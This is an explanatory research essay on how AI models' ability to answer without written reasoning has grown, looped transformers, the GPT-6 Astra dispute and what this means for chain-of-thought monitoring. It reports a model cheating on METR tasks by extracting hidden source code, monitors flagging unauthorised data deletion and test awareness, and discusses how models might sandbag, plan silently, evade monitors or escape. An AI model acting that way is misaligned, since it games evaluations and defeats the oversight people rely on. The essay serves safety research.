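METR's latest horizon, about five hours for Opus 4.5 on software tasks, is about 100 times the latest immediate horizon, about three minutes for GPT-5.5. This ratio doesn't isolate the benefit of reasoning, because the two figures come from different tasks as well as different models. Ward and colleagues used mostly short questions, while METR's tasks are programming, machine learning and computer-security jobs in which its agents can run code and correct their mistakes.

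METR says its human times are probably too long for experts who already know the project. In other domains it found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam used internal company data to estimate 80% horizons on real work, and got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

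As with a single trend, a constant error of this kind changes the ratio of horizons but not how fast the ratio grows.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the variation between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

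Growth rates are still not perfectly comparable. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, and METR's public data can't rule this out. If so, the recorded times would understate how long those tasks take relative to easy ones, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 METR tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

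Models that reason in writing crossed this easy stretch before models that don't, which would have made the gap appear to widen faster for a while. But Fithian's result is about software tasks, and nobody has shown that the same stretch exists for immediate answers.

### Did written reasoning cause the widening?

Ward and colleagues say the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the improvement since then has come from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning within a single forward pass. If they are right, horizons with reasoning should have grown faster once developers began training models to reason at length, while immediate answers should have improved slowly.

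The first part of the prediction fits METR's data well. Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that METR's horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, then about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about METR's revised tasks, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. It links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and which developers use to teach models to reason. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of spending on computing. The doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

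Written reasoning may account for most of the progress since GPT-4. OpenAI's models fit that explanation closely up to late 2025, since their immediate scores on Greenblatt's competition problems barely rose from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1, a period in which OpenAI introduced its reasoning models. But Anthropic's models also improved at answering immediately, and their scores on the same problems more than doubled from Opus 3 to Opus 4.5.

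METR's trend also reflects tool use as well as reasoning in text. An agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Better training in this kind of work would lengthen the agent's horizon on software tasks even if its chains of thought did not get longer or better. All of this passes through readable text, so it is broadly consistent with the explanation. Separating the effects of reasoning and tool use would require running a series of models on the same tasks with both, with reasoning alone, and with neither.

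### METR's newest horizons

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to give a precise time horizon for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its revised task set. That set has 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them.

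GPT-5.6 Sol added a different difficulty. In its June 2026 evaluation of the model, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
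| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | not given here |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | not given here |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, but it doesn't regard any of the three figures for Sol as robust.

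METR published its next update on November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal, who cites the news site The Information, recent models including Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The new task set includes much longer tasks, but most of its figures for how long people take are estimates.

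### Reversed or only interrupted

The best available comparison is between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, because AISI measured both models' immediate horizons on competition mathematics. Taking a work week as 40 hours and METR's standard figure for Sol gives a rough picture:

| Model | With reasoning, software | Immediate, mathematics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | 3.6 minutes | about 190 |
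| GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | 30.9 minutes | about 80 |

The ratios themselves mean little because they mix software with mathematics, but the fall between the two models is informative. Astra's immediate horizon was 8.6 times as long as Sol's, so its horizon with reasoning would have had to grow by the same factor, to about 97 hours, or more than two work weeks, to keep the ratio from falling. If Sol's horizon with reasoning was actually longer than the estimated 11.3 hours, the ratio fell even further. The ratio would have stayed about the same only if Sol's horizon with reasoning was near 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval. METR also changed its tasks between the two measurements, which could have moved the ratio either way.

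Other results with reasoning suggest a smaller jump than the one in immediate answers. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scored 166 on an index of many benchmarks from the research organisation Epoch AI, compared with 162 for Sol and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Astra was behind Fable 5.1. But the improvement was uneven across programming tests. OpenAI reports a rise from 72.7% to 74.1% on DeepSWE and from 37.3% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

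So Astra very probably narrowed the gap, but Fithian's finding is a reason not to make too much of the size of the change. If extending the horizon from 2 to 30 minutes is also easy for models answering immediately, most of Astra's jump was in the range where a longer horizon requires the least progress.

The narrowing could be temporary. The testers estimate Astra's immediate horizon at 18.7 minutes, about 2.2 doublings above the old trend. If both trends resume from their new levels and horizons with reasoning double every 182 days, the ratio between the two horizons will grow back by those 2.2 doublings in a little over two years. At METR's latest doubling time of about 3.6 months, this will take just under a year.

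The gap will keep narrowing only if immediate answers keep improving faster than answers with reasoning. At METR's latest pace, the time horizon with reasoning grows about tenfold in a year. To keep the ratio between the two horizons from widening again, the horizon for immediate answers would have to pass three hours by September 2027, far more than it would reach at its old pace.

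## Why immediate answers improved

Astra's sudden jump may not have the same cause as the slower rise before it. Anthropic's and Google's models got much better at answering immediately in 2024 and 2025, and as far as outsiders know, they were ordinary transformers. But Astra, according to press reports, runs text through some of its layers more than once. Each possible cause should improve some models and some kinds of question more than others, so existing measurements offer a rough test of them.

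### More layers and parameters

A deeper model can carry out more steps that build on earlier ones before it answers, and a model with more parameters can store more information and do more computation at each layer. If size were the main cause of the improvement, larger models should score higher than smaller ones released around the same time, and scores should rise over the years about as fast as models grow.

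Larger models generally give better immediate answers, from the eight versions of GPT-3 to Anthropic's three tiers. Depth in particular seems to matter a lot. In Ward and colleagues' experiments with open-weight models, about 1.3 times as many layers was enough to double the time horizon for immediate answers. They have little confidence in the exact figure because the experiments had several confounders, such as deeper models tending to have more parameters.

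Model depth has probably grown too slowly to explain the whole trend. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, finds that the depth of open models rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters they use per token. It estimates that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will grow about 1.22-fold a year, doubling every three to four years. If each doubling of the horizon takes 1.3 times as many layers, the horizon would double 0.76 times a year, about three-quarters of the growth that Ward and colleagues measured.

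Redwood Research also reports that open models have hardly become deeper in recent years, so added depth can't explain much of their improvement. GPT-3 had 96 layers in 2020, while the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61. Yet the open models DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 beat GPT-4 by 12 and 15 points on Greenblatt's contest problems. Parameter count doesn't explain the rest either, since Llama 3.1 8B matched the direct GSM8K score of a PaLM model 67 times its size. Larger models do better than smaller ones from the same period, but newer models also do better than older ones of the same size.

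### Better stored knowledge

More knowledge probably wasn't the main reason models improved, since it would have helped most on questions of knowledge and hardly at all on random arithmetic. The best models of 2025 improved about as much on arithmetic as on contest problems. Astra gained 44 points over GPT-5.5 on chess puzzles but only 10 on crossword clues, which mostly require thinking of the right word. Opus 4.5 could recall nearly all the individual facts in Greenblatt's multi-hop questions but failed to chain them together in most cases.

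Where a model stores a fact may matter more than whether it knows the fact. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. For 95% of the facts, the training data also included two-hop questions that combined them. The other 5% appeared only on their own.

An ordinary eight-layer model eventually learned to answer new two-hop questions about facts from the larger group, but it never learned to combine facts from the smaller group, however long it was trained. It could still find the bridge entity that links the two facts, so the failure came at the second lookup. Kohli and colleagues explain that training did not push the model to store these facts in its later layers, because no training question required them there.

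More varied training text could therefore help a model chain facts it already knows. This would fit Astra's trouble with obscure facts. Rohan Subramani, who wrote the 24 prompts that Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both answered, estimates that when at least one hop needs a fairly rare fact, Astra can handle at most roughly four or five hops and Sol two or three. But a rare fact may also just be harder to recall, and his results don't separate the two effects.

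### Practice that shortens a procedure

A model could also learn to do in one pass what used to take it several written steps. Redwood Research cites 2024 work by Deng and colleagues that trains models to do this. The model has the same number of layers but wastes fewer of them, much as a student who recognises a 3-4-5 triangle doesn't need to calculate the third side. This should help most with the kinds of problem that a model trains on most.

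Training models to reason in writing may have improved their immediate answers, since the best immediate scores on contest problems started to climb quickly in late 2024, when developers were beginning to train models to reason at length on mathematics and code. But such training evidently doesn't guarantee better immediate answers. OpenAI pioneered it, and its models' immediate scores on those problems barely changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1.

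Astra provides some indirect evidence that immediate answers improved during reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports that Astra writes shorter chains of thought than Sol and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty. Astra is also much better at following instructions about what its chain of thought may contain. This control increased during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. Better control goes along with better immediate answers, and Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, says that this correlation holds across a few generations of models. It would be natural for both to have improved during reinforcement learning, but a correlation between models can't show that immediate answers did.

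Practice doesn't explain well why Astra succeeds on questions that nobody is likely to practise. For example, Astra answered Subramani's four-hop question about the Danube correctly 70% of the time. Practice is unlikely to have taught the model that whole chain, but it may have reduced the computation each step needs, which would let the model do more steps.

### Contamination

Leaked answers should raise scores only on old, published problems. They could account for part of Astra's 30.9-minute horizon in mathematics, as AISI warns. Subramani's best guess was at first that OpenAI had trained Astra on the test problems, but he dropped that suspicion after Astra answered questions he had just made up. Scores also rose on randomly generated arithmetic, so contamination is a reason to doubt particular scores but not a general cause of the trend.

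### How recurrent depth works

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, repeatedly runs the vectors at every position in the text through the same block of layers, feeding the block's output back in as its input. After a certain number of loops, it converts the last vector into a token as usual.

The looped block may include all of the model's layers or only some of them, and the number of loops can vary. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes a design in which a learned router gives each token one, two or more passes, so that easy tokens can use fewer.

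Looping can help when a model stores two facts in the wrong order to combine them. If a model identifies John Lennon in layer 20 but stores his wife's name in layer 10, a second loop runs layer 10 again with Lennon already in the model's vectors, so the model can retrieve Yoko Ono.

A looped model does more computation before each token, and it can still write a chain of thought, as Astra does.

### Counting opaque serial depth

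Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation without readable text. Redwood Research measures it by counting any operation that turns two 32-bit numbers into one as one step. Operations that can run in parallel count together as one step.

Its worked example is Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers. In 22 of them, the attention step takes a chain of 45 operations and the second step takes 28, which makes 73. In the other four, attention covers the whole text of up to 32,768 tokens instead of the nearest 512. This adds six steps, for a total of 79. Turning the final vector into a token takes another 32 steps:

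22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

The same arithmetic gives the depth of two imaginary looped versions of the model:

| Design | Distinct layers | Passes through them | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1 | 1,954 |
| All its layers, looped twice | 26 | 2 | 3,876 |
| Half its layers, looped twice | 13 | 2 | 1,954 |

In the last row, the block has 11 layers of the kind that uses less compute and two of the kind that uses more. Looping twice doubles the depth of a stack of layers, except for the 32 steps at the end. If the stack is half as tall, looping twice can leave the depth unchanged.

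The count measures how long a chain of steps can be, not how useful the steps are. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, performs a simple 100-step normalisation twice in each of its 61 layers. That adds up to 12,200 steps, although each normalisation works on only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned. Redwood Research considers this a flaw in its definition.

### Experiments with small looped models

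Two models of equal depth can also differ in how well they chain facts. Kohli and colleagues compared their ordinary eight-layer model with a four-layer block looped twice. The looped model had half as many distinct layers, but it learned to combine facts that had appeared only separately in training, and the ordinary model never did. Looping the block four times instead of twice cut the training needed to learn this from 7,000 passes through the data to about 2,000.

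In further tests, extra loops let a trained model follow longer chains than any in its training data. But too many loops made its answers worse, so adding loops can't extend the chains indefinitely.

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, gave a looped model a harder version of the test and found that looping wasn't enough. They used two separate sets of 500 entities and trained the model on two-hop questions about only one set. With two loops, it correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about that set, but only 8.3% of those about the other.

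The model found the bridge entity almost perfectly in its first loop, even on the unfamiliar set, but passed the result to the second loop in the wrong form. A transformer starts from a standard vector for each token, and the vector that came out of the first loop was only loosely similar to the bridge entity's standard one. When Fu and colleagues blended the two vectors in about equal parts, without retraining, accuracy on both sets came close to 100%.

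This supports Balesni and colleagues' guess that their models couldn't chain two invented facts because a model may represent an entity differently as an answer than as a starting point. It also shows an advantage of written reasoning, since a model that writes "Lennon" reads the name back in the form in which it first learned to use it. Fu and colleagues' design passes both kinds of vector from one loop to the next, and reached near-perfect accuracy with much less training than a plain looped model.

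Results on ordinary text are less dramatic. Kohli and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Saunshi and colleagues, who trained models on 250 billion tokens. At equal depth, looped models leaned more towards reasoning but memorised less and predicted text less well, as one would expect from models with fewer distinct layers to store facts in. Astra's gains over GPT-5.5 follow a similar pattern, large on chess and chains of lookups but small on crosswords, although the two models surely differ in many other ways.

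### The dispute over Astra

The Information, a technology news site, reported shortly before Astra's release that the model used recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) writes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* that OpenAI used the technique in part of the model. Several OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited the use of recurrent depth to keep the model's reasoning legible.

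OpenAI attributes Astra's abilities mainly to general progress. Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that with "improved pretraining performance", models "become much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki had earlier written on X that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Korbak attributed Astra's lower monitorability to "a jump in intelligence" and ruled out architectural changes as the cause.

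These statements don't rule out looping as a cause of Astra's better immediate answers. Korbak was explaining why Astra is harder to monitor, which is a related but separate question. The system card says that OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture isn't behind Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but it doesn't name a cause when it discusses immediate answers. Looping could also explain the "improved pretraining performance" if it lets a model learn more from the same training. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power.

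An increase in depth could also explain most of Astra's improvement even if Astra is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, so Redwood Research considers it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as they were. AISI found that the horizon doubled 3.1 times from Sol to Astra. A 2.3-fold increase in depth would be enough to produce that gain if 1.3 times the layers doubles the horizon and loops work as well as extra layers, though neither assumption is safe.

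Pachocki's statement also doesn't specify whether his figure is for one token or a whole response. The difference matters because in some looped designs, an early loop at one position can read what a late loop produced at an earlier position. The chain of hidden computation can then grow with the length of the text, even if each token gets only a few loops.

Subramani objects that greater intelligence "just doesn't feel like an explanation at all". He argues that some specific mechanism must let Astra retrieve more facts in sequence. He suspects that looping helps more than one would expect from the depth count, partly because a looped model gets several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. The comparison between Kohli's looped and ordinary models supports this directly, at least for small models.

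He also argues that a loop can pass back much more information than a single token can, because the information doesn't have to be turned into text. In Gemma 3 1B, choosing one of 262,144 possible tokens conveys at most 18 bits, while the vector at each position takes up 18,432 bits. This could make a loop more powerful than a written step. But it doesn't explain why Astra outperforms Sol when neither may write anything, because an ordinary transformer also passes full vectors from each layer to the next. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that the extra information can interfere if the next loop can't use it.

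*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* makes a different case against OpenAI's explanation. Its author would have expected a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes in mathematics based on Astra's general capabilities, which leaves at least 1.8 of the 3.1 doublings unexplained. That range is only a judgement, but Astra's results with reasoning support the argument because they show no comparable leap. Its lead over Sol on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks was small.

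However, immediate answers had already improved sharply with Opus 4 and GPT-5.2, neither of which was reported to use looping. Longer training alone can also produce abrupt gains. Kohli's models memorised their training questions early and learned to combine facts much later, quite suddenly. But the ordinary models never learned to combine facts that had always been kept separate in training.

Raschka calls looping "just a tiny architectural tweak". That may be true of the code, but it doesn't show how much looping changes what a model can do in one pass. Most plausibly, Astra benefited from both better training and greater depth, but no one has published a measurement of how much each contributed.

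### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The cleanest experiment would be to train a looped model and two ordinary ones on the same data. One ordinary model would have the same number of layers as the looped model but use each only once. The other would have as many layers as the looped model runs in total, counting repeats. If the looped model beat only the first, extra depth would be the cause. If it also beat the second, as in Kohli's experiment, reusing the same layers would itself help. The experiment would have to be much larger than Kohli's, because large models learn most facts in many contexts and may already store them in several layers.

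OpenAI could test some of this using Astra alone. If the model still works with fewer loops than usual, OpenAI could reduce the number and measure how much worse its immediate answers get. It could also test versions of the model saved at different points in training. A high score straight after pretraining would favour Pachocki's explanation or the architecture, while a steady rise during reinforcement learning would favour practice.

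Astra could also be compared, more roughly, with ordinary models that other developers released at about the same time. If they showed a similar jump, looping would not be needed to explain Astra's. If they stayed near the old trend, the cause would more likely be something particular to OpenAI, but that could be its data or training as easily as its architecture. Leading developers rarely publish their designs, so an outsider might not know which models are ordinary.

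Open-weight models avoid this problem. Raschka names Nanbeige 4.2 as the first notable one to use looping. Researchers could teach it pairs of invented facts, as Balesni and colleagues did with Llama 3 8B, and do the same with an ordinary model of similar size. If Nanbeige succeeded where the ordinary models in the earlier study failed, that would be strong evidence for Subramani's explanation, because memorised answers or broader knowledge could not account for the result.

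## What the trend implies for reading a model's reasoning

Improvement in answering without written reasoning matters for oversight, whatever caused it. A common argument for reading chains of thought is that a model can't carry out a complicated harmful plan without writing part of it down, where a monitor can find it. This argument covers fewer plans as models become able to work out more before writing anything.

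### The argument from necessary written reasoning

Korbak and colleagues set out the argument in 2025. It has three premises:

1. The most harmful actions take many steps of reasoning that build on each other.
2. A model can't complete that many steps without writing some of them down.
3. People, or the monitors they build, can understand what the model writes.

If all three are true, a model planning such an action will leave some readable evidence. That evidence may not be enough to reveal the plan, because the model could write down only the parts of its reasoning that look harmless.

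The first premise is plausible for actions such as sabotaging research or a model copying itself to an outside computer, which require planning and avoiding detection. But Korbak and colleagues say it is an open question whether all of the most serious harms need difficult reasoning. If people routinely trust an AI system with high-stakes decisions, a single bad decision could do a lot of damage.

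The third premise depends on training. Models learn language from human text, so by default they use words much as people do. Anthropic reports in its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview that replacing the model's written reasoning with a paraphrase didn't hurt its performance on mathematics problems. If the model had been using its words as a private code, the paraphrase should have scrambled the code and hurt performance. However, a technical error gave the program that assigns rewards access to the written reasoning in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. This could have taught the model to write reasoning that looks good, and Anthropic doesn't know whether it had a significant effect.

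Better immediate answers weaken the second premise. The number of layers still limits how many dependent steps a model can take without writing them out, but more tasks now fit within that limit. *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, states that standard designs "cannot perform long sequences of reasoning without using the CoT". That can remain true even as the sequences models can manage without it get longer. On competition mathematics, the limit was under four minutes of human work for GPT-5.6 Sol and about half an hour for Astra.

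For this argument, how well a model answers without written reasoning matters more than how much written reasoning helps it. Suppose a harmful plan would take a person ten minutes to work out. If a model's time horizon on that kind of problem was 30 minutes without written reasoning, it would succeed more often than not, whether its horizon with written reasoning was an hour or a week.

Anthropic relies partly on the gap between what its models can do with and without written reasoning. Mythos Preview's horizon in mathematics is much longer with a chain of thought than without one, and Anthropic concludes from this and similar evidence that the model should be significantly less capable covertly than openly on tasks that benefit from sequential reasoning. This is reasonable for tasks too long for the model to do silently, but it doesn't rule out covert work on shorter ones. Anthropic concedes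 that these may include subtle sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). It also has no broad tests of which dangerous tasks its models can do without extended reasoning.

Such tests would be needed for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for methods to establish that models can't cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone.

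### What a model could plan in a few minutes

Ward and colleagues thought GPT-5.5's three minutes might be enough for some single decisions, such as whether to comply with an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They thought three minutes was probably too little for complex long-term planning, such as deciding to collude with other copies of the model or to behave well in training only because that earns rewards. They expected that the 25 minutes they forecast for 2030 would allow "much more subversion". The testers' best guess for Astra, 15 to 40 minutes, already includes that figure.

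This is alarming only if the time horizon measured on benchmarks also applies to planning. Astra often fails multi-hop questions from Subramani that a person could answer in under two minutes, which is a reason to doubt that it does. A horizon measured on math problems may therefore overstate how much Astra can plan silently.

Subramani prefers to ask how many hops a dangerous behaviour needs. He guesses that simple sandbagging takes zero to three, sandbagging that determined testers couldn't detect takes a moderate to high number, and escaping or seizing power takes many. He puts the limit for fairly rare facts at two or three hops for Sol and four or five for Astra, so simple sandbagging would have been possible before Astra. These numbers are his rough intuitions, and nobody appears to have measured them.

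Astra's results on puzzles also suggest that mathematics gives longer time horizons than other kinds of tasks would. The next table gives its horizons on separate tests from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, using the median of the random redraws.

| Test | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 24 minutes | 17 to 41 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.7 minutes | 2.6 minutes to 1.6 hours |
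| Sudoku | 1.5 minutes | 1.3 to 1.7 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 1.2 minutes | 50 seconds to 2.1 minutes |
| Tower of London | 17 seconds | 14 to 23 seconds |

Tower of London and chess require thinking several moves ahead, which seems closer to planning than most contest problems are. Astra's horizon is about 85 times as long in mathematics as on Tower of London.

Other results point the other way. On the suite's numerical test of strategic reasoning about scheming, GPT-5.5 scored 68% and Astra scored 92%, but Astra's score is too close to the maximum to give a useful horizon. The test covers a relevant subject, but each question specifies what to work out. A model planning on its own would first have to find an opportunity and decide which questions to ask.

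A limit of four or five hops, measured on recalled facts, could also be too low for an AI agent. The agent's instructions, files and earlier results are already in its prompt, and models can chain facts much more easily when they don't have to recall them. Depending on the task, Astra's silent planning could fall well short of its mathematics horizon or go well beyond the limit found with multi-hop questions.

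### A lower bound that may still be too high

Ward and colleagues describe their horizons as a lower bound, partly because better prompting might raise the scores. The tests also count only reasoning done without any written help. A model could in principle learn to put some of its reasoning into innocent-looking text and exceed its measured horizon without a monitor noticing.

These are reasons to think a model could do better on the benchmark questions, but they don't make the figure a lower bound for planning, which is a different task. A model can take shortcuts on familiar types of problem, and it can quickly do some work that takes people a long time. If a problem takes a person three minutes because it is mostly long multiplication, a model that solves it silently may not be able to silently weigh up options that would take a person three minutes to consider.

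A 50% horizon is also a low standard of reliability. Astra's 80% horizon is only about 60 to 90 seconds. If a plan required ten decisions, each of that length, and all had to be correct, Astra would succeed about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), assuming independent errors. Plans that leave room for mistakes would succeed more often.

### Repeating short silent steps

In the discussion of *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a reader argued that even four minutes gives a person plenty of time to consider whether to escape and how to begin. An agent on a long task could do this much thinking any number of times. The length of one silent step would then be a poor guide to what the agent could achieve over hours of work.

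How far this goes depends on what one step can pass on to the next. An ordinary transformer could repeat the same silent reasoning at the next token, but it would run out of layers at about the same point. To get further, it needs something new in the text, such as a sentence it has written or the result of an action. (Some designs with recurrent depth relax this restriction.)

Repetition gives an agent many short decisions rather than one long plan. Those decisions can still add up, because a model with a consistent aim could favour it at each choice without ever working out a complete strategy. A monitor would see the model's actions but would have to infer their purpose from the actions alone.

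Another reader replied that 15 to 60 minutes isn't enough for real long-term planning or for getting past good monitors, as long as AI companies are moderately competent and the measured horizons are accurate. The reader doubted both conditions, especially the first, and worried more about the trend than about Astra. This seems the more careful interpretation of the current figures. But it depends on good monitoring of actions, because reading the chain of thought can't catch a plan that never appears there.

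### What a model can do and what it does

All these tests measure what a model can do when it can't write out its reasoning. They don't show whether it would hide anything if it were free to write. Ward and colleagues point out that some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues think monitors can use this tendency, but warn that it is less dependable than a need to write, because later training could weaken it or a model could override it.

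The developer's choices also affect how much a model writes. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that in almost every setting, reading the chain of thought was substantially more effective than watching only actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model reasoning for longer could roughly match a larger one reasoning briefly and was easier to monitor, but it needed more computing and performed slightly worse. OpenAI calls this trade-off a "monitorability tax".

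OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, but Astra did better in OpenAI's tests of conduct. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra could have received fewer flags because its reasoning reveals less, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since serious cases include visible actions such as deleting data without permission. Astra also more often showed awareness that it was being tested, in 9.6% of tasks against 2.8% for Sol, but the difference in flags remained when OpenAI excluded those tasks.

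AISI's half-hour horizon also measures capability. AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it avoid monitoring, but didn't test whether Astra succeeds in doing so and made no claim about how easy Astra is to monitor overall.

### Proposals for routine reporting

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability evaluations in their system cards, and suggested tests of reasoning without written steps as one kind of evidence. Ward and colleagues later asked companies to track no-CoT horizons specifically. The most detailed plan is Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release. It proposes that developers regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models, with outside verification. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the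 best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Outsiders wouldn't have to see the designs, since interviewing employees and giving those employees a way to report concerns might be enough.

As an additional or alternative measure, Redwood Research suggests comparing no-CoT ability with overall ability. A new design or training method that raised no-CoT scores much more than expected from past improvements in overall scores would be a warning sign. Developers would first fine-tune the model on similar tasks so that its scores came closer to its actual ability.

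Developers can learn a model's depth earlier than its horizon. Sheffield and colleagues note that a developer can work out depth before training, while the design can still be changed. But ordinary training can change how a model uses its layers without changing how many it has. If Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as Pachocki says, a report of depth alone might have given little warning of an 8.6-fold longer horizon in mathematics. Sheffield and colleagues therefore present depth as a complement to no-CoT tests.

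Fortune (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industrywide standard for monitorability. He warned that other companies might go further with less legible designs even if OpenAI didn't.

Developers' disclosures about how well their models' reasoning can be monitored are still incomplete. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind against five indicators. These cover outside access and architecture, the quality of the chain of thought, and how well monitoring works, but they don't include a no-CoT horizon. Each indicator had been reported by at least one developer, but no developer had reported all five.

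No leading developer appears to publish a no-CoT horizon with each new model. OpenAI has come closest, by printing AISI's mathematics figures for Astra and Sol in the Astra system card. Anthropic evidently has horizons for Mythos Preview with and without a chain of thought, but it compares them only in words in its risk assessment, and a footnote to the comparison is redacted to protect intellectual property.
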